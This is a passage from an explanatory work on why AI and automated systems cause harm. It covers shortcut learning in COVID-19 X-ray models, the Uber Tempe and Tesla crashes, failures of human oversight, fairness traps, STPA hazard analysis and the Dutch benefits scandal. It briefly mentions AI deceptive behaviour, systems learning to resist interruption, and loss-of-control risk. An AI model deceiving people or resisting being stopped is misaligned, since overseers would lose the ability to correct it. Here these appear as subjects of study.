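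Models that read chest X-rays and CT scans did no better. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, a separate review, started from 2,212 studies, kept 415 after an initial screening, examined 62 in detail and found no model of potential clinical use. Diagnostic Imaging's *Image-based machine learning models for COVID-19 diagnosis not suitable for clinical use* reports that many datasets took their COVID-19 images from adults and their other images from children. A model trained on such data can score well by telling adults from children.

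### Shortcut learning

A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but does not reliably do so elsewhere. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examines models that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, using techniques that show which parts of an image influence a model's output. The models appeared accurate but relied on features unrelated to the disease, such as text markers on the image and how the patient was positioned, and they did worse on images from new hospitals. Researchers had often taken images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another, so a model could get the answer right by recognising the image's source.

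Ordinary testing misses this. Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 X-rays of patients with COVID-19, each with a letter printed in the corner, and hospital B supplies 1,000 X-rays of patients without COVID-19, with no letter. A model that looks only for the letter will classify all 2,000 correctly. If the developers hold back 400 of these images for a final test, the model will get those right too, because they come from the same two hospitals.

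A third hospital, which also prints the letter, then uses the model on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have COVID-19. The model flags all 1,000, 900 of them wrongly. If hospitals A and B had each supplied 500 images of each kind, the letter would have predicted the diagnosis correctly only half the time, and training would have pushed the model towards some other feature. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) point out more generally in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* that accuracy on held-back data is informative only if the data in use will be similar, which is often not the case.

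Shortcut learning falls between misalignment and functional failure. Like the health-care model, the X-ray model did what its training rewarded. But it has no useful ability in a new hospital, whereas the health-care model could forecast costs for new patients. This also separates it from goal misgeneralisation, which Großmann describes as a system behaving competently in a new setting but pursuing the wrong goal. The X-ray model is best described as a functional failure caused by poor specification, since its training data did not distinguish between finding the disease and recognising the hospital.

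Developers can investigate further by training the same kind of model on data in which hospital and disease are unrelated. If the new model detects the disease, the problem was in the original data. If it does not, the method may be too weak, or the images may not contain enough information for anyone to diagnose the disease. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that developers need better training data, a better-chosen prediction task and tests on data from elsewhere.

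### Why harm alone does not prove misalignment

Nobody had shown that the cancer adviser or most of the COVID-19 models could do their tasks, so we could infer little about their objectives from a bad result. Großmann argues more generally that nobody can infer misalignment from outcomes alone. Accidents or events outside the model can lead to harm even when a system is aligned, and misalignment doesn't always cause harm. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, count unauthorised or deceptive behaviour as misalignment even if it does no damage.

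Much of the difficulty comes from the word "intention", which can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or a result the user would have approved of. If investigators choose among these after the harm has happened, they can describe almost any bad outcome as unintended, and no evidence could count against a diagnosis of misalignment. Großmann compares this to judging with hindsight. Courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time, and he thinks investigators should likewise judge a system against a target fixed beforehand. In his example, an AI system in the year 2000 invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and this fits everybody's intentions at the time. If transformers later contributed to severe social harm, a test based on outcomes would classify the system as misaligned decades after the invention.

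*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) similarly objects that a definition of misalignment that covers every unforeseen harm condemns all technology. Cars and cattle farming, for example, both contribute to climate change, which nobody intended. The paper separates "strategic" systems, which change the world while they optimise their reward, from "agnostic" ones, which learn from data without changing the world in the process, and treats only strategic misalignment as an alignment problem. This category is too narrow. The health-care model would count as agnostic because it learned from stored records, yet its harm followed directly from the choice of label.

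Other researchers use the word more broadly, in a sense close to "social judiciousness". Großmann cites Gabriel and Keeling (2025) as an example. This usage is attractive because it prevents a developer from escaping criticism by choosing a convenient target. Raji and Dobbe object to accident analyses that assume a benevolent designer, because the people who control a system sometimes know that it works against others and go ahead anyway.

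Both sides have a point, and investigators can respect both by judging separately whether the system departed from its target and whether the target was a good one. A target fixed beforehand can include requirements that nobody wrote down. No one tells a cleaning robot to leave the vase intact, but any owner would have said so if asked. The standard from negligence law works here too, since it covers what a careful developer could have foreseen. It excludes the transformer example but includes much that developers leave out of their specifications.

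### Four questions for investigators

These distinctions lead to four questions, which investigators can ask about any harmful system. A single failure may get more than one "no".

| Question | What "no" means | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Could the system do the task under the conditions of use? | Functional failure | Withdraw it until independent tests show that it works, or give up the task if it is impossible |
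| Did it do what its designers specified? | Misalignment with the specification | Change the training, limit what the system can do and monitor it |
| Did the specification match the intention? | A wrong objective or a poor proxy | Change the label, the reward or the instructions |
| Was the intention acceptable to affected people? | A conflict between people | Negotiate, regulate or decide not to build the system |

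To answer the first question, investigators need to test the system under realistic conditions. A sepsis alert, for instance, has to detect sepsis in patients at the hospital that uses it. For the second and third, they should rely as far as possible on evidence from before the harm, such as contracts, design documents and the training objective. The fourth matters because, if the answer is no, technical work can make things worse. If a company deliberately used a filter to keep out carers, a more accurate version would keep out more of them. If all four answers are yes and people were still harmed, the cause may be bad luck or something outside the model, such as how staff used its output.

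For the Oncology Expert Advisor, the answer to the first question is no, because doctors could not use it with current patient data. Public evidence does not settle the second. The answer to the third is probably no if Raji and Dobbe are right about the sources, since guidelines and articles are a poor substitute for experience with individual patients. Few people would object to the aim of better cancer care. The remedy was ordinary product testing, and MD Anderson could have tied its payments to evidence that the tool worked with the hospital's own records and stopped long before spending $62.1 million.

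For the COVID-19 models, the answer to the first question is yes for a handful, no for those that relied on shortcuts, and unknown for most of the rest. The shortcut models pass the second question because they did what their training specified, but they fail the third because the data specified the wrong task. Hardly anyone would object to the intention. The remedies are larger samples, images of infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals, and independent tests before any doctor relies on the results.

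The answers remain disputed for Watson for Oncology, a separate IBM product. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, trained it by entering how they would treat patients with particular characteristics. *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine* explains that its recommendations rest on this training and not on insights drawn from the millions of pages of medical text it had processed. Hospitals in several countries tried it. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, covers 26 studies from China, South Korea, Thailand, India and the United States. The system's agreement with the hospitals' own specialist teams ranged from 23.2 to 95.83 per cent. Agreement was generally lower for older patients, for advanced disease and in places where the recommended treatments were hard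 to get.

Low agreement with local specialists does not show whether the system could do its task, because the specialists might have been wrong, or both treatments might have been reasonable. To find out, investigators would have to compare how patients fared. If the designers specified that the system should reproduce practice in New York, it may have met that specification. Whether it also matched the intention depends on whose intention counts. IBM was offering the expertise of a leading hospital, while a hospital in India may have wanted the best treatment that its patients could obtain and afford. Some patients might still want to know what a New York specialist would prescribe, even if they could not get it.

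Each interpretation calls for a different response. If the advice was medically worse, hospitals should have stopped using it. If it was sound but did not fit local conditions, IBM could have removed unavailable treatments from the list or retrained the system on local decisions. Retraining would have raised agreement with local doctors almost automatically, but it would have taken away the outside opinion that some hospitals had paid for.

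## Why do human supervisors so often fail to prevent the harm?

Organisations that expect a model to make mistakes often ask a person to catch them. Many company procedures and laws rely on this arrangement, called human oversight. The hospital that used the health-care model also relied on it, but its doctors corrected little of the racial disparity. Crash investigators have documented other failures of oversight in much more detail.

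### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system. A paid operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

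| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car or the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | The car continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No response |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | No response |
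| 2.6 | A bicycle, at first standing still, then moving along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | The software detects an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | No change | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | No change | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
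| 0.02 | No change | The operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software tracked Herzberg throughout but never recognized that she was crossing the road. It predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It therefore treated Herzberg as a series of new objects and lost the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would normally follow its lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only after consistently classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

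The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they programmed the one-second delay. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision; otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The operator received no alert when the delay began, so the first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact.

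Uber was relying on her to be watching already. Camera footage showed her looking down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and her phone records showed that a television programme was streaming throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond in time. Her lawyers disputed part of this account, saying that she was looking at work messages on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023).

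Her managers could have noticed, because every test car had a camera pointed at the operator. But supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, such checks caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, and Uber dismissed nine of them. NTSB investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance award.

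Until the autumn of 2017, each of Uber's test cars carried a second employee, who noted unusual events on a laptop. After a tablet made the note-taking simpler, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no background in safety management. Arizona did not require companies to submit a safety plan before testing.

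The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, and called them "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

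The legal consequences fell mainly on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to Meyer (2019). A year later, a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, in a letter quoted by WAMC (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had announced the sale of its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora in 2020, for $4 billion according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

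### A Tesla, a robotaxi and a school alert

Customers behave much like Uber's operator, who was a trained employee. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S that was using Autopilot, driver-assistance features that control speed and keep the car in its lane. The Tesla hit the trailer at 74 mph, killing its driver. Neither he nor the car had braked, and the collision warning had not sounded. He had touched the wheel for 25 seconds out of 37 minutes on Autopilot, according to EHS Today (2017).

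The Tesla driver could have overridden Autopilot at any moment. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the NTSB gave the probable causes as the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by allowing him to disengage from driving for long periods. A separate federal investigation found no defect in the car. Popular Science's *Tesla’s fatal crash can’t be blamed on software errors* explains that engineers had designed the emergency braking to prevent rear-end collisions, not to work reliably when a vehicle crossed the car's path. The NTSB asked six manufacturers to find better ways of detecting whether drivers are paying attention. In December 2023, after a further federal investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars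 in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran taxis with nobody at the wheel, so oversight depended on remote staff and regulators. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but hit her as well, and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over, so the taxi drove on and dragged the woman about 20 feet. Engineers whom Cruise hired to study the crash concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

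Regulators then had trouble finding out what the taxi had done. Cruise staff played them a video but did not mention the dragging, and poor internet connections kept some officials from seeing it, according to a 2024 report Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports, and it later admitted submitting a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

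A correct human review did not prevent harm in Baltimore County, Maryland. In October 2025, a gun-detection camera system flagged a teenager's crisp packet outside Kenwood High School. The school district's security staff looked at the images, saw no gun and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the boy. The district's superintendent and the system's supplier, Omnilert, both defended the system by saying that its purpose was to prompt a human review. That describes the detector fairly, but it leaves out the surrounding procedure, which let the principal act on an alert that security staff had already cancelled.

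### Why people miss the errors

People monitor an automated system less closely when it usually works, which psychologists call automation complacency. The NTSB cites studies that found it in industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation and shipping. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, so improving a system can make its supervisor less effective. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued in a separate statement that Uber's managers had become complacent too, since they removed the second employee when testing seemed to be going well.

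Over-reliance is a closely related problem, in which people trust a system with tasks it cannot do. The Tesla driver treated a driver-assistance system as if it could drive by itself. Over-reliance is also common outside driving, even when people are not bored. For example, an official may accept a computer's recommendation because it looks objective or because disagreeing would take effort.

Even an attentive supervisor needs enough time to act. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law-journal article about the Vasquez case, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. Nobody could have avoided the crash in the 0.2 seconds between Uber's alert and the impact. Vasquez had longer only if she was already watching the road, which was her job, but people are bad at doing that for hours at a time. Volvo's simulations suggest that its disabled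 warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. That would have given a distracted operator little time to react, but far more than Uber's alert did.

After an accident, people tend to blame the person nearest to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator who had limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. The Tempe case fits in part, because prosecutors charged only Vasquez, although Uber had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking and stopped assigning a second operator. But she had real control, and she broke a rule she knew. Elish's idea is most useful here as a reason to keep investigating after finding an operator's mistake, even if the operator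 is partly to blame.

Human supervisors may have little power to change the conditions that make their mistakes likely. Vasquez could have put her phone away, but she could not have re-enabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking or put a second employee in the car. Landsberg thought the crash was predictable except for its time and place. If he was right, punishing one operator would do little to prevent similar crashes.

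### What experiments show about oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid fully automated decisions, and others require that officials can overrule the algorithm or that their involvement is "meaningful". Green compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. They tend to accept bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

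Green also argued that policies requiring human oversight can do harm. A nominal human check makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and it shifts responsibility from the agency that bought the algorithm to the front-line staff who use it. He would require the agency to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that the proposed oversight works in practice. The public or its representatives would review this evidence before the agency could go ahead.

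Later experiments mostly support his view of human reviewers. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment similar to the invented hiring filter, in which 528 people chose between job applicants using simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, they chose White and non-White applicants at similar rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one racial group, participants followed them up to about 90 per cent of the time. A recruiter who reviews a biased ranking may therefore add little protection.

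Expertise and training do not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. The doctors could consult a chatbot's suggestions on six written cases. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the others. The trial was small, and because the errors were planted, it shows how doctors respond to bad advice but not how often they would receive it.

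Human judgement helps under some conditions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the system alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better at the task than the system. This is a problem for oversight, because organisations usually adopt a model hoping it will outperform their staff.

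A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, covering more than 100,000 women, had better results. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the trial, an AI system scored the images first, and for half the women the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read them. The system also marked suspicious areas. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reported that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, against 5.0 with the usual method. Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings, and false alarms rose only slightly. Follow-up results published in 2026 showed that no more cancers came to light between screenings with the new method than with the old one.

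The radiologists had advantages that Uber's operator lacked. Examining images was their normal work, so they stayed in practice and could check the system's score against what they saw. They did not have to react within seconds, and the system directed a second reader to the images that most needed one. The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it cannot show which advantages mattered most. It also does not show that the radiologists would notice if the AI system began to fail.

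### What the vocabulary of AI safety leaves out

Raji and Dobbe used the Uber and Tesla crashes to test the list of safety problems that Amodei and colleagues drew up in 2016. They treated both as cases of unsafe exploration, in which a system causes harm while its developers are still learning from its behaviour. News reports focused on the engineering failures, such as software that could not tell a white trailer from the sky. Raji and Dobbe argued that these products were in effect undergoing public tests, so people should have expected such failures and asked why the safeguards against them did not work.

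Uber's managers had a way to monitor their operators, and the Tesla would have obeyed its driver, but people did not use these safeguards. AI safety researchers had terms that seemed to fit such cases, but the terms do not cover safeguards that people leave unused. "Absent supervision" describes a system that operates when its supervisor is not there to correct it, and "safe interruptibility" means that a person can stop a system without the system learning to resist. Raji and Dobbe concluded that the vocabulary of AI safety mostly covers what the developer controls, such as the reward, the training and the system's effects on its surroundings. It has few terms for supervisors who stop watching, managers who do not check, or members of the public who never agreed to take part in a test.

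They incorrectly state that the NTSB declared Uber's inadequate safety culture to be the official cause of the crash. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and placed safety culture behind several of the contributing factors. It also criticised technical choices, including the delayed braking and the disabled Volvo system. The crash therefore supports a more modest claim than theirs: technical and organisational faults combined, and an investigation limited to either kind would have missed part of the explanation.

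"What the developer controls" can include more than the model. Uber was both developer and deployer, and it controlled the staffing, the cameras and the rules as fully as it controlled the software. Tesla did not employ the driver, but it decided how long he could keep his hands off the wheel. Much of what Raji and Dobbe found missing was outside the model but within the developer's control, which is one reason to map who controls what in a system before looking for the fault.

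### Would a better model have prevented the crashes?

There is good evidence that automatic braking would have prevented the Uber crash or made it less severe. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the British research centre Thatcham Research also recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed down considerably before impact. When Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, the car recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the point of impact and braked in time. Overdrive's *DOT report on fatal 2016 Tesla crash with tractor-trailer* reports that US regulators thought braking by the Tesla could have prevented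 the Williston crash.

When a model improves, people also supervise it differently, which can offset part of the gain in safety. Suppose a driving system makes 10 dangerous errors in 10,000 hours and its operator catches nine, which leaves one crash. Engineers then cut the errors to one in 10,000 hours, but the operator now expects none and catches only 30 per cent of them. The expected number of crashes is 0.7, so the roads are only 30 per cent safer even though the system makes one-tenth as many errors. The improvement is still worth having in this invented example, and once errors become rare enough it outweighs any loss of attention. Engineers can reasonably conclude that improving the model is the better investment, since automatic brakes do not lose attention. But until errors are that rare, a company that removes safeguards because its model has improved may lose most of the benefit.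 Companies that ask people to supervise AI agents face the same trade-off.

The car in the Tempe crash already had a better braking system than Uber's, which was Volvo's own emergency braking. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands should take priority. When testing resumed in December 2018, Volvo's system stayed on, a second employee was back in the car, and a new camera sounded a chime whenever the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

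## How is a model analysed together with the institution that uses it?

The Tempe crash had causes in Uber's software, staffing and supervision, so an investigator has to study all three. Two methods are more specific, and so easier to follow, than general advice to look at everything. Fairness researchers have listed five mistakes that designers make when they ignore the institution that uses a model. Safety engineers have a step-by-step procedure for finding out how an institution could lose control of a danger. A benefits scandal in the Netherlands and Amsterdam's later attempt to build a fairer fraud model show what the two methods can find.

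### Five errors of abstraction

Programmers manage complexity by abstraction, describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that researchers who tried to make machine learning fair had ignored too much, because fairness belongs to whole systems such as criminal justice or employment, and a score is only one part. They describe five "traps", and their main example is the software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date.

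The *framing trap* is a failure to model the whole system in which fairness matters. The software produces a risk score, but defendants care about whether the judge releases them, sets bail or detains them, and judges do not follow the scores consistently. Suppose the software recommends detention for 200 out of 1,000 defendants in each of two groups, and its designers advertise this as equal treatment. If judges overrule 100 of those recommendations in one group and 20 in the other, they detain 100 people from the first group and 180 from the second, so the designers' guarantee does not extend to the detentions.

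Designers fall into the *portability trap* when they move a tool from one social setting to another without checking that it still fits. Programmers value reusable code, so the same method may rank job applicants and score defendants. An employer whose CV filter wrongly passes an applicant wastes a little time on an interview, but a court that wrongly rates a defendant as high-risk may keep an innocent person in jail. A correction that suits one setting may therefore not suit the other. Selbst and colleagues compare this with light bulbs and generators that French engineers designed for a development project. The equipment failed in West Africa, partly because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share generators and pay for electricity.

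The *formalism trap* is treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a social idea. In US law, an employer may not fire someone because of their race but may be free to fire the same person for another reason. A formula that uses only outcomes cannot distinguish these cases. Definitions of fairness also conflict. When ProPublica journalists criticised the risk score COMPAS because its error rates differed between groups, its makers replied that it was equally accurate for each group. Mathematics alone cannot determine which standard a court should use.

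In the *ripple effect trap*, designers overlook how a new tool changes the people and values around it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion. Defendants may give false answers to a questionnaire once they know it affects their score. Courts that use risk scores in sentencing may come to favour locking up dangerous people over rehabilitation, because the scores help them do the former and do not measure the latter.

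The *solutionism trap* is the assumption that the best answer must involve technology. A county that wants to jail fewer people before trial could release everyone charged with a non-violent offence. A team that starts with a risk model may never consider this option.

Selbst and colleagues suggest checking for the traps in reverse order. The logistics company with the hiring filter would start by asking whether it needed a filter or just more recruiters. If it still wanted a filter, it would ask how recruiters and applicants would react to it, and whether its measure of a fair ranking left room for appeals. Then it would check that the vendor's tool suited warehouse jobs, and that the analysis covered recruiters' decisions as well as scores. It could stop at any point, and if it went ahead, it would publish the remaining problems as limits on the tool's use.

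Dobbe and Wolters (2024), in *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, object that the list's advice is general and lacks evidence from practice. Andrus and colleagues also warn that technical fields may skilfully avoid the traps while putting off the underlying risk. For example, engineers who design robots to work around people often represent a person as a disturbance that the controls must absorb. Their model then includes the person, but not the employer who decides how fast that person has to work.

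### Safety as a problem of control

Engineers traditionally explained an accident as a chain of failures, and tried to prevent accidents by making each part more reliable. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that this is no longer enough, because many accidents now happen while the parts are working as designed. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. No part of any car had failed, but the motion of the ferries triggered the devices, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks could clear the decks.

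Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, takes control actions on a process and receives feedback about the results. It chooses these actions using a process model, which represents the current state of the process. Accidents often begin when this model is wrong. At the University of Graz, for example, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, which were the same as those in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not show this, so the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Giving them the missing feedback was a better remedy than retraining them or buying stronger pedals.

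An analyst draws these loops as a diagram called a control structure, with higher authorities above lower ones. Downward arrows stand for control actions and upward arrows for feedback. The diagram shows who has authority over whom, without implying that anyone obeys orders or reports truthfully. Drawing it can be enough to expose a serious flaw, such as an official who can stop a process but gets no feedback on it.

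The same diagram can include managers and regulators. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, as operators restarted it after maintenance. They were heating it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. That had been true of the original catalyst, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. As the pressure rose, an automatic system closed the gas outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare. This trapped the gas. The operators had no information about how fast the temperature was rising, thought the restart was going too slowly, and added heat. Leveson then traces the causes to managers and regulators. Operators without the necessary experience had written the restart instructions, and no safety expert had reviewed them. Government inspectors mostly checked that the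 company had the right procedures on paper.

Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. In their main example, an automatic system applies an aircraft's brakes:

- The controller does not take an action that is needed. The system fails to brake after landing.
- The controller takes an action that causes danger. The system brakes during take-off.
- The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order. The system brakes several seconds after touchdown.
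- The controller stops too soon or continues too long. The system releases the brakes while the aircraft is still moving fast.

This list is the core of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step procedure that can be applied to the hiring filter.

1. *Define the losses and hazards.* The people with a stake in the system list the losses they will not accept, such as a capable carer losing the chance of a job. The analyst then names the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is that the company rejects people whose ability nobody has assessed. Turning this round gives a constraint: the company must assess people's ability before it rejects them.
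2. *Draw the control structure.* It includes the filter, the recruiters, their manager and the vendor, with the actions and feedback that connect them.
3. *Find the unsafe control actions.* The analyst takes each action in turn and applies the four types. An entry names the controller, the type, the action, the context and the hazard. One entry would read: "The filter sends a rejection when a low score results from a gap in employment", with a reference to the hazard.
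4. *Explain how each unsafe action could happen.* The training labels may reflect old prejudices. Recruiters may never learn how rejected applicants perform elsewhere. Or a recruiter may ask for a second look after the system has already sent the email.

The third step must include the context in which an action is unsafe, because a designer would leave an action that was always unsafe out of the system. STPA also assumes the worst conditions and does not estimate probabilities, so an analyst records a dangerous action even if a safeguard exists. At Uber, an analyst would still have needed to list the delayed braking even though an operator was present.

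### What happens when analysts apply it to machine learning?

Leveson's method comes from aviation, defence and similar industries, where the usual losses are deaths and wrecked equipment. Researchers have only recently applied it to machine learning, and most studies so far test whether people can use it rather than whether it prevents harm.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The researchers introduced participants to STPA and to an older method, failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each part could fail and multiply scores for severity, occurrence and detection. Participants thought that both methods could give useful structure to their work but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. These were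 first reactions, mostly from interviews of about an hour, so they show interest in the method but give little evidence of its results. Rismani and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which Martelaro and co-authors interviewed eight practitioners and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

Dobbe and Wolters studied financial firms in late 2021 and early 2022. The firms had routines for building, releasing and monitoring models, but these centred on technical measures and mostly left out the surrounding decisions, staff and institutions. Dobbe and Wolters used the literature to derive eight dimensions along which a system can become vulnerable, and checked them in interviews with staff and with outsiders such as auditors. They then drew up guidelines based on Leveson's work, but had not yet tested the guidelines in practice.

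Other researchers have modified STPA. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed earlier attempts and remarked that nobody could tell how effective or general they were without a systematic review. Their version adds the steps in which developers collect data and train the model. These steps matter because faults such as bad labels enter long before anyone uses the system. They tried their version on an automatic emergency braking system. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) offers guidelines for applying STPA to harms other than death and damage to property.

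Researchers have recently extended the method to the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes human extinction, economic collapse and authoritarian control among the harms to consider. One constraint in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) is that safeguards must always match the abilities of the deployed model. If the model's abilities exceed what the safeguards can handle, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Engineers could test whether a system meets this constraint, though a model's abilities are difficult to measure.

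### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance that covers much of their childcare costs. The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance, and parents must later be able to show that they were entitled to it and paid their own share. After a widely reported fraud by a gang in 2013, politicians pressed the office to be stricter.

That year the office began using a model that scored applications by their risk of being incorrect. Amnesty International described it in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model learned from past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system gave no reasons for its scores, so they had to work out why an application was supposedly risky.

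Many families came under suspicion without the model, so better software would not have helped them. Special teams investigated whole childminding agencies, and in one case the office stopped the allowances of more than 200 families because they used the same agency.

An investigation could ruin a family financially because of the repayment rule. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share, or had made some other minor error, the office reclaimed the entire allowance for the year. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000, of which the allowance covers €10,000, and the parents can document only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. Under a proportional rule, they would keep 11,500/12,000 of the allowance, about €9,583, and repay €417, but the office would demand the full €10,000. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros over several years, and officials refused payment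 plans to parents they judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence.

The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld full repayment for years. In October 2019 it ruled instead that parents who had paid part of the costs could keep a corresponding part of the allowance.

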